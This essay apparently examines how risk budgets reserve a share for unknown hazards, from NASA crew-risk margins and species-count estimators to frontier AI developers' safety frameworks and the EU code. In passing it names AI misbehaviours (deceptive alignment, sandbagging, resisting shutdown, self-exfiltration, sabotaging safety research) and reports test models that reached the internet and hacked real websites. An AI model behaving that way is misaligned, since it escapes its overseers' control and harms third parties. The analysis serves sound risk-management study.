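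The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent group that advises NASA and Congress, had raised the problem in its report for 2011. In its report for 2014, the panel warned more specifically that the actual risk of the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. It said that "a healthy margin should be maintained" below the threshold and pointed out that the first volume of NASA's safety handbook already called for such a reserve.

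NASA (2014) adopted these margins as guidance in the handbook's second volume, which has sections on developing them and a worked example for missions in low Earth orbit. But Benjamin and colleagues, writing after the panel's 2014 report, still described safety policies as not requiring a margin. Research continued with *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016), which examined SpaceX's Falcon 9, the rocket that would carry crews to the International Space Station.

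### Artemis and commercial crew

Benjamin and colleagues recommend a large margin for programmes with new technology and deadlines, and NASA's Artemis programme to return astronauts to the Moon has both. In March 2026, NASA's inspector general published the programme's limits on the risk to crews. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*, the threshold for losing the crew on the first two landing missions is about 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) treats the same numbers as estimates of the risk. The difference matters because the risk budget uses a threshold as T and an estimate as C.

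The inspector general also gave figures of 1 in 200 for a 210-day commercial crew mission to the space station and 1 in 10 for the Apollo Moon missions. Shuttle managers thought they were operating at a risk of 1 in 100, but the risk on the early flights was actually 1 in 10, according to the report.

| Limit on total risk | Highest calculated risk with a margin of 1 | With a margin of 4 | With a margin of 9 |
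|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis landing mission, 1 in 30 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 300 |
| Commercial crew mission, 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The lunar landers probably belong in one of the last two columns. Both companies' designs depend on refuelling in space, and Spaceflight Now points out that nobody has attempted this on the scale SpaceX plans. If NASA accepted a mission with a calculated risk of 1 in 30 and the multiplier turned out to be 5, the true risk would be 1 in 6. A commercial crew capsule that has made many flights needs a smaller margin. The figures reported in 2026 include no separate number for missing risk in either programme.

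NASA has some time to add a reserve for unknown hazards, since it now plans the first Artemis landing for 2028, according to *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*. Artemis will have made only a handful of launches by then, too few to demonstrate 98% reliability with 90% confidence, which Guarro calculates would take 114 launches without a failure.

NASA declined to give a risk figure for Artemis II, which launched four astronauts on a flight around the Moon on 1 April 2026. In 2022, before an uncrewed test flight, it had put the risk to the Orion capsule at 1 in 125, KRDO reported. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, told reporters that the new mission's risk was probably worse than 1 in 50 and better than 1 in 2, and that there was too little data to be more precise. He also doubted what the calculations meant, saying that impacts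 by micrometeoroids and orbital debris are the largest danger to crews in NASA's models, but the last two disasters began during launch.

The shuttle's history supports Honeycutt's doubts, but those doubts are also the reason for having a margin. NASA can't show that it has kept a margin unless it states both the calculated risk and the limit.

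## Estimating undiscovered hazards from the record of discoveries

NASA could quantify the risk it had missed in the early shuttle only after losing two crews. Ecologists try to estimate what is missing from a species list while they are still compiling it. If a butterfly collector has caught many species only once, more trapping will probably turn up new ones. Few common species probably remain to be found once the collector has caught almost every species on the list dozens of times. An analyst can apply the same reasoning to accidents by treating each kind of accident as a species and each incident as a catch.

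A record of how often each kind of hazard has occurred preserves past surprises as evidence that there may be more, unlike the count in Kaplan and Garrick's category for unlisted scenarios.

### Kinds seen once and kinds seen twice

Suppose an agency has reports of 200 incidents involving AI systems and sorts them by kind. Most kinds have occurred many times, but 6 have occurred only once and 3 only twice. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on German ciphers during the Second World War, developed an estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind:

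f₁/n = 6/200 = 3%

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of incidents. This works because, if the next incident comes from the same mixture as the past ones, a report picked at random from the file can stand in for it. Exactly 6 of the 200 reports have no other of their kind among the remaining 199, so the next incident's chance of being new is about 6 in 200.

A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many kinds the agency has not yet seen, using f₂ for the number seen exactly twice:

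unseen kinds ≥ f₁²/(2f₂) = 36/6 = 6

The result is a lower bound. If a kind occurs λ times on average in a record of this length, the chance of not seeing it is e^(−λ), of seeing it once λe^(−λ), and of seeing it twice λ²e^(−λ)/2. Summing these over all kinds and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number of unseen kinds is at least the square of the expected f₁ divided by twice the expected f₂. The two are equal only if all kinds are equally common, so when some are much rarer than others, more than 6 are missing. A thousand further hazards, each causing one in a million incidents, would add only about 0.2 to the expected number of kinds seen once, so the agency would have almost no sign of them.

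Both results are also imprecise because there are so few rare kinds. If two of the six kinds seen once each happened once more, f₁ would fall to 4, f₂ would rise to 5, and the estimated number of unseen kinds would drop from 6 to 1.6.

A discovery curve plots the number of kinds of hazard found against the number of incidents. It usually rises steeply and then flattens, and its slope at any point is the chance that the next incident will reveal a new kind. If the slope stayed at 3%, the next 200 incidents would reveal 6 new kinds. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives a formula that accounts for the flattening and predicts about 4. Ecologists normally extrapolate only until the record has doubled in length.

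### A week of random tests on an image library

Böhme, a computer scientist, applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds many random inputs to other software and checks for crashes. Böhme counts each path that an input takes through the code as a species. Most new paths are harmless, but an input that causes a new kind of crash also counts as a new species, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash.

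Böhme ran a popular fuzzer for a week on a library that browsers use to read images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated number of unseen paths | about 1,430 | about 110 |

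By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and no crashes. The estimate at 12 hours was probably much too high, since the fuzzer found only about 450 more paths after that. The chance of finding a new path did fall steeply, as the estimates indicated, but the 24-hour estimate of 110 remaining paths was too low by a factor of nearly three, since the fuzzer went on to find about 300 more.

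Even so, the tester learns much more from a week without crashes than Kaplan and Garrick's analyst learns from years without an unlisted accident, because the tester also counts thousands of harmless discoveries. An AI developer could likewise count near misses and odd but harmless behaviour. However, the limit on the chance of a crash applies only to inputs this fuzzer can generate. Attackers who design inputs to cause a crash, like people trying to misuse an AI model, do not choose their inputs at random.

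Later work found that the usual estimators can overstate or understate the risk. Many fuzzers save inputs that reach new code and build further inputs from them, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the test. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the estimators substantially understate the risk in this situation. A tester might have to continue for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

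The Good-Turing estimate can also be far too high when discoveries arrive in clusters. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give a hypothetical example in which a program's hundredth test run enters a rarely used branch and executes about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen in only one run jumps from 4 to 1,021. Good-Turing divides this number by the 100 runs and gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are 3, so their estimate is 3%. On real programs, their method's median error was one fifth that of Good-Turing. An agency that tracks AI incidents could use the same correction when a single investigation uncovers several new failures.

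### Surprises on the road

Developers of self-driving cars also need to know how many dangerous situations they have not yet met. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two hypothetical cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Engineers test each car for a billion miles, so each meets about 1,000 surprises. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000. Applying the two estimators to Koopman's example gives:

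| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | once per 100 million miles | once per 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | nearly all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Expected number of kinds seen once | almost none | about 990 |
| Expected number of kinds seen twice | almost none | about 5 |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | close to 0% | about 99% |

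A regulator could easily tell the cars apart by the number of kinds of surprise seen exactly once, but not by the total number of surprises. For the car with 100,000 kinds, Chao's formula correctly gives about 99,000 unseen kinds. If engineers fixed every problem they found, the car with 100 kinds would have almost no surprises left, while the car with 100,000 would go 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

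Koopman thinks real roads are more like the second example. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that the number of unusual situations is effectively infinite, that retraining a car on one of them may not work, and that larger fleets will meet more of them. A reserve large enough for a hundred test cars could therefore be too small for ten thousand cars on the road, even if the risk per mile stays the same.

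Developers can also track how often surprises occur without estimating how many kinds are left. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) proposes using this rate to decide whether a car is ready for the road. If testers meet a surprise every hour, passengers probably will too. The measure works only if staff look for surprises, including harmless ones, and distinguish situations nobody planned for from ordinary software bugs. A rising rate can mean that the car has become worse or that its surroundings have changed.

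### Hazards on the AI developers' lists

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the severe dangers they test their models for. If new dangers were becoming rarer, these lists should be growing more slowly. The table shows when several categories appeared or changed. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Date | Developer | Hazards added or changed |
|---|---|---|
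| September 2023 | Anthropic | Starts with misuse for CBRN weapons, and models that replicate on their own |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Starts with cyberattacks, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Starts with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and automated AI research |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Gives automated AI research its own threshold |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds deceptive alignment |
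| April 2025 | OpenAI | Tracks biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and studies replication, sandbagging and the bypassing of safeguards |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation and draws attention to models that resist shutdown |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds a threshold for stealth and situational awareness |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Covers harmful manipulation and loss of control in a separate framework |

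A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it.

If every new label counts as a discovery, there were five in 2025 (deceptive alignment, sandbagging, the bypassing of safeguards, harmful manipulation and resistance to shutdown) and two in 2026 (stealth with situational awareness, and loss of control). The drop is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the numbers are tiny and most of the labels name hazards that are not really new. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) already described models that copy themselves, automate AI research and adapt to attempts to shut them down, all under "model autonomy". A strict analyst might count only deceptive alignment as a new kind of hazard.

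A simple count of hazard categories can mislead because developers remove categories and later restore them. Persuasion was one of OpenAI's four categories in 2023, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it and tracked only three. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later, Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). OpenAI then brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws. Developers also merge categories. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework combined misalignment and automated AI research into one domain, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

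The lists are also short by design. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the danger meets five criteria, including that it can be measured. OpenAI could therefore recognise a danger but leave it off the main list for lack of a test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise covers the areas where the company thinks severe harm is most likely, though it continues to look for others. The dates show when developers changed their policies, which may be years after somebody first described the danger.

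### The MIT repository and incident records

A much larger collection of hazards is the AI Risk Repository, in which researchers at MIT gather the risks named in published frameworks. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives its approximate growth:

| Version | Frameworks added | Entries added | Entries per framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 23 |
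| April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 22 |

The number of entries per framework has not fallen, which suggests that discovery is not slowing. But two frameworks that list the same danger can each add an entry, and long reports add more entries than short ones. Discovery has almost stopped if it is measured by the repository's broader subdomains, whose number rose only from 23 to 24 while the researchers added about 1,100 entries.

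Neither reading is reliable. A broad subdomain can absorb a new hazard without anyone noticing that it is new, as the "diffuse sources" category can for a polluted lake. The frameworks also influence each other, because people who write them read earlier ones. *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024) reports that the average framework mentioned 34% of the original 23 subdomains and the most complete mentioned 70%. If 43 frameworks each had an independent 34% chance of mentioning a given hazard, the chance that all of them would miss it would be less than one in 50 million, but that calculation doesn't hold for frameworks that draw on each other. No number of frameworks will reveal a hazard that nobody has imagined. Repeated fish stock assessments have the same problem when they all share one mistake.

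Incident records are better suited to the Good-Turing method because they count events. One of the frameworks in the December 2025 update analysed 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) describes a tool that shows incidents and published risks side by side, by domain and subdomain. For each year, an analyst could count the kinds of incident that occur once or twice and see whether the share of new kinds is falling.

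The estimate would depend heavily on how finely the analyst divided the categories. With 499 incidents and 24 observed subdomains, at most 23 subdomains can have occurred exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate cannot exceed 4.6%, however strange the incidents were. If the analyst put every incident in its own category, because no two are identical, the estimate would be 100%. For a risk budget, a sensible rule is to count an incident as new if the existing safeguards were not designed to stop it. This ties the categories to what the reserve has to cover, although people will still disagree about particular cases.

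Uneven reporting also biases the estimate. Journalists are more likely to write about the first fraud of a certain type than the five-hundredth, which makes new types look too common. If the imaginary agency's 200 reports left out 200 other incidents of common kinds, the estimate should be 1.5% instead of 3%. When a company keeps an embarrassing new kind of failure secret, the estimate comes out too low.

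### From the rate of novelty to the size of a reserve

Even a perfect estimate of how often new kinds occur would not determine the reserve, because it says nothing about how much harm they do. Suppose 3% of incidents are of new kinds and each does s times as much harm on average as an incident of a known kind. New kinds then cause this share of the total harm:

0.03s/(0.97 + 0.03s)

| Harm from a new kind, compared with a known kind | Share of total harm from new kinds | Risk multiplier |
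|---|---|---|
| the same | 3% | 1.03 |
| 10 times | 24% | 1.3 |
| 100 times | 76% | 4.1 |

The middle column shows the share of the target that the budget would need to hold in reserve, which ranges from almost nothing to three quarters. The count of kinds doesn't help in choosing a value from that range. New kinds of hazard could well do more harm than familiar ones, since nobody has prepared for them, and they can affect many systems at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman pointed out to Yoshida that if 98% of a fleet's cars coped when every traffic light failed, 20 cars in a fleet of 1,000 would still be in trouble at the same moment.

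A listed hazard can also become much worse without adding to the count. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks. Cyberattacks had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, so a count of new kinds of hazard would have missed the change. A reserve meant to cover underappreciated hazards would need evidence other than this count.

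The most serious difficulty for AI is that both estimators assume the next incident comes from the same population as the earlier ones. Koopman warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every software update and every change in a car's surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. In Böhme's test, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the library's code after ten minutes, and the extrapolation predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes. It actually reached 83.3%, because its adaptive method had suddenly reached new code. A forecast made after one day, looking half a day ahead, was accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, but by then little was changing.

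A new AI model with abilities that earlier models lacked could produce a similar jump, and the agency could not predict it from old incidents. The agency could limit the estimate to incidents since the latest major release, but would then have very little data. If there were 20 such incidents and 6 kinds had occurred only once, the estimate would be 30%, with a wide margin of error. The shuttle's missing risk also changed in steps rather than smoothly with each flight.

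### Forecasting rare behaviour that developers can name

Developers can make better estimates when they already know which behaviour to look for. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one question in a million will probably pass a test of 1,000 questions, but will almost certainly give such an answer at least once in ten million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict these dangerous answers from the small test.

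Jones and colleagues estimate the probability, p, that a model will respond to each question with the unwanted behaviour, even if its first answer was harmless. They then convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the highest-scoring questions, the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how likely the worst question in a much larger set would be to produce the behaviour.

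The method was tested on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When it used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own files elsewhere.

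A factor of ten is a large error for a risk budget, but a forecast with that error is more useful than recording zero because no failure appeared in the test. Jones and colleagues assumed that users would ask the same sorts of questions as the testers, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new purposes for it. A developer could use such a forecast to set the allocation for a listed hazard, such as help with making chlorine gas, but has to name the behaviour before measuring it.

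## Frontier AI: what current safety rules set aside for the unknown

Current safety rules for frontier AI include the frameworks that developers write for themselves and the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models. The code does not require a numerical reserve for unknown hazards, and no leading developer is known to hold one. Developers have not set a numerical target for total risk, so they have no total from which to hold back a reserve. They keep several buffers, but nearly all of these protect against errors in measuring dangers they have already identified.

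### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

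*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A developer needs a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm, to turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Suppose 50 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 1 in 2,000. If a regulator lets AI add at most 1 in 1,000 to that yearly chance, each group's chance may rise to 3 in 100,000. The developer then has to find the test score at which a model would triple a group's chance of success, and that score becomes the capability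 threshold. Every one of these numbers is hard to estimate, especially the test score.

A developer that starts from the capability skips this calculation and doesn't know how much risk its threshold permits. Separate thresholds also don't limit the total. If each of three listed dangers is allowed to add a risk of 1 in 1,000, AI is allowed to add 3 in 1,000, and a fourth danger would raise that to 4 in 1,000. Aviation regulators addressed this, at least in principle, by assuming a hundred catastrophic failure conditions from the start.

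Anthropic once came closer to having a total target. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, listed the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. It never put a number on that level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed only to its own plans and treats the stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Countries sharing a carbon budget face the same problem.

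### Buffers around a known capability

Developers test models at intervals, so a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic was to test a model whenever its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods) had grown fourfold, and to keep a sixfold buffer below the danger level. If a capability becomes dangerous at 600 units, the warning level is 100. A model tested at 99 units is next tested at 396, when it would still have to grow by about half to reach 600. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, also planned early-warning tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training on a finished model.

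Anthropic (2026) still publishes an October 2024 review in which it admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It had relied instead on past observations and rough estimates, which it considered a minimal risk as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale. In the same update, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

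An interval measured in months protects less when progress speeds up. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. If progress were twice as fast, it would grow 81-fold, because developers would make two years' progress in one.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
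| 81-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 5.6-fold | 32-fold |

A sixfold buffer would easily last six months at the normal rate but would run out after about five at the doubled rate. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, but it must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, so it should not have to wait for the next report to address a sudden jump in capability.

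A developer can also set a warning level below the level it considers dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by AI systems that do AI research, as a possible early warning. The company considers growth of between 1,000-fold and 10-billion-fold in a year dangerous. Against the baseline of ninefold growth a year, that is roughly 3 to 10 times the normal pace, so a warning at twice the normal pace leaves only a modest margin below the low end of that range.

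Such a warning works only if people can tell when a model has triggered it. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, has twice reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning level. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

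Some AI developers respond to uncertainty with more caution, as EPA does in its limits for drinking water. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models before tests were conclusive because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than its Claude Opus 4.5, because it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had reached a threshold for automated research.

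Each of these buffers is tied to a named capability. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, however early and cautious, gives no warning of a danger nobody thought to test for. Some of the safeguards the test triggers would still help against such dangers. For example, security that prevents a model from being stolen also prevents thieves from misusing it in ways nobody has listed.

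Once a model has passed a threshold, the buffer is gone and safety depends on whether the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access path that stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, ran there without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic closed the path on the day it learned of it. It had already listed this danger but had not expected the protection to fail in this way.

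### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a safety margin. The voluntary code gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm, or "systemic risk". In Commitment 4 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), companies promise to specify what makes a systemic risk acceptable and to use those criteria to decide whether to go ahead with a model.

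Companies normally do this by defining tiers of capability for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They then apply the margin, which has to allow for gains in capability after testing, tests that understate what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Under the code, each company decides how large the margin should be.

All of these are errors about risks the company has already identified. The company applies the margin to each identified risk, so an unidentified danger has no margin, just as an unsuspected pollutant has no TMDL. The company must also judge whether a model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. It could include an allowance for unidentified dangers in that judgment, but the code does not require one.

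The code requires companies to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. They must also look for other risks through a structured process that draws on past incidents and experience with similar models, and some of their tests must be open-ended, to reveal unexpected behaviour. This search should reduce the number of unknown hazards, but it makes no allowance for those it misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, fairly describes the chapter as guidance on protecting models against "foreseeable harms".

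### A risk rating raised for uncertainty

In its August report, Anthropic tries more directly to assess dangers missing from the list. The assessment covers misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts in ways a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The company divides the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts: harm through eight listed pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment. The listed pathways include a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning later models' training data, and copying itself out of the company's control.

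The part for any other pathway has the same role as Kaplan and Garrick's category for unlisted scenarios, but Anthropic does not give it a number. Under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", Anthropic argues in essence that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it can think of. One reason to doubt this argument is that the mechanics who were asked why a car would not start put too little under "other".

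Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) further objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a company lists eight dangers and prepares for each, its success against those eight reveals little about how it would handle a ninth. The eight would be a fair sample only if the company had not designed its defences with them in mind. Similarly, a student's score on practised exam questions is a poor forecast of their score on new ones.

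Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In one set of tests, according to Mowshowitz, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. The rating therefore changed because of evidence from outside the report's three main threat models, which do not include cyberattacks.

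This resembles a reserve in one respect, because Anthropic assumed more risk than its own arguments implied, but nobody can calculate how much more. If "very low" meant 1 in 10,000 and "low" meant 1 in 1,000, the risk multiplier would be 10 and the equivalent reserve share 90%. If "low" meant 2 in 10,000 instead, the multiplier would be 2 and the share 50%. The higher rating also had no fixed consequence. Whatever the rating, the policy requires Anthropic to explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision.

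Anthropic has since used delay as a margin. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Delay can also help with unlisted dangers, because staff may discover them before the public gets the model. But a pause in releases does not cover use inside the company, where Anthropic, in its policy, expects the risk of sabotage by AI to be greatest in the near term.

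### The argument over numerical targets

Developers avoid numerical risk targets partly because they do not trust the estimates they would have to compare with those targets. Anthropic says in its August report that the probabilities connected with automated research are difficult to assess and that it has no consensus on a specific figure. It also says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

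Koessler and colleagues take this problem seriously and add three others. AI is a general-purpose technology with both harmful and beneficial uses. A numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost, and what to do when all of this is uncertain.

On the other side, they argue that a limit set in advance would stop companies from estimating a risk first and then deciding that it is acceptable. It would also help companies spend safety money consistently across different dangers and bring their decisions closer to what society will accept. A company that commits to a level of risk can change its safeguards as better ones appear, whereas a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may lock in poor ones.

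They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve. In the long run, they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies had promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could base them on capabilities instead of estimates of harm. Markus Anderljung, one of the three authors, later helped lead the drafting of the EU code, which also puts capability tiers first and lets companies add risk estimates.

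The estimates are unreliable, which is a good reason for companies not to base release decisions on a single number. It is a weaker reason to have no number at all, because every capability threshold already permits some risk, whether or not anyone has calculated it. Verbal ratings are no more reliable and are harder to dispute. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium" for the misalignment risk that Anthropic rated "low", but neither term is strictly defined, so it is unclear what evidence would settle the matter.

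The incentive to produce low estimates would be a serious problem for a reserve too, if the company that calculates the known risk also decides how much it has missed. Outside review can help, depending on its terms. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but reviewers who see only a company's report can't easily find what the company left out.

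More recently, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) catalogued these gaps in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which covers each stage of risk management, from deciding how much risk is acceptable to identifying, analysing and reducing it. They observe that most AI-specific standards were written for narrower systems, and that the newer practices of advanced AI companies often conflict with established risk management or may undermine it. They deliberately propose no solutions, and so no risk target or reserve. They also warn that a stage with few open problems on their list may be one that researchers understand too poorly to describe its problems. Likewise, a company's list of hazards may be short because the hazards are poorly understood.

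Ziosi and colleagues point to two proposals from 2025 that adapt established methods to AI. Wisakanto and colleagues offer systematic ways to identify and analyse risks, and Campos and colleagues offer a complete framework for managing them. Both proposals draw on nuclear power and aviation. These methods could give AI developers better estimates of known dangers, but they would not automatically include a reserve for unknown ones, because neither industry deliberately holds one back from its numerical targets.

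## How large an AI reserve would be, and whether capability jumps should raise it

A regulator who wanted a reserve for unknown AI hazards could find a precedent for almost any size. Earlier cases range from no reserve to nine tenths of the total, and officials set most of the reserves for some other purpose.

| Case | Reserve share | What it covered | Basis | Later experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
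| Polluted rivers and lakes | usually 10% | Errors in the model for one pollutant | Custom | Simple models are off by 30% to 40%, but few waters have kept to every allocation |
| Room for future polluters | 0.2% to 43% | Expected growth | Policy and the needs of existing sources | Hardly used on the Columbia River by 2025 |
| Safe dose in drinking water | 0% to 20% | Growth, errors and unknown sources together | Policy | No test |
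| Pacific fisheries | 4.4%, later about 6% | Errors in stock assessments | Past disagreement between assessments, and accepted 45% odds of overfishing | Overfishing in 6% of US stocks with a known status, mostly for reasons other than the buffer |
| Carbon budget for 1.5°C | 17% suggested in 2018, 2% in 2021, about 5% now | Feedbacks missing from climate models | A round guess, then a sum of estimates | The missing amount may be 4 to 12 times the present deduction |
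| Airliners | 0% | Nothing | Target divided among 100 assumed failures | Boeing had listed the hazard behind the 737 MAX crashes but rated it too low |
| Nuclear plants | 0%, but slack equal to 40% for early deaths and 80% for cancer | No stated purpose | By-product of simpler goals | About 4 times as many core melts as predicted, and perhaps 10 times in the early years |
| Crewed spacecraft | 0% for the shuttle, 50% to 90% in later guidelines for new systems | Unknown and underappreciated hazards | Hindsight | True risk 3.5 to 5 times the known risk before Challenger |

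The shares are not strictly comparable. The Pacific council's buffer, for example, would have been 45% if the council had accepted only a 5% chance of overfishing.

Still, the size of a reserve depends a lot on where it came from. The reserves between 2% and 20% are based on custom, policy or gaps that scientists had already estimated. Apart from the nuclear slack, which nobody planned, the large reserves for missing risk come from comparing predictions with the accidents that followed. No regulator requires those large reserves. NASA's are guidelines, and the NRC could relax its plant goals.

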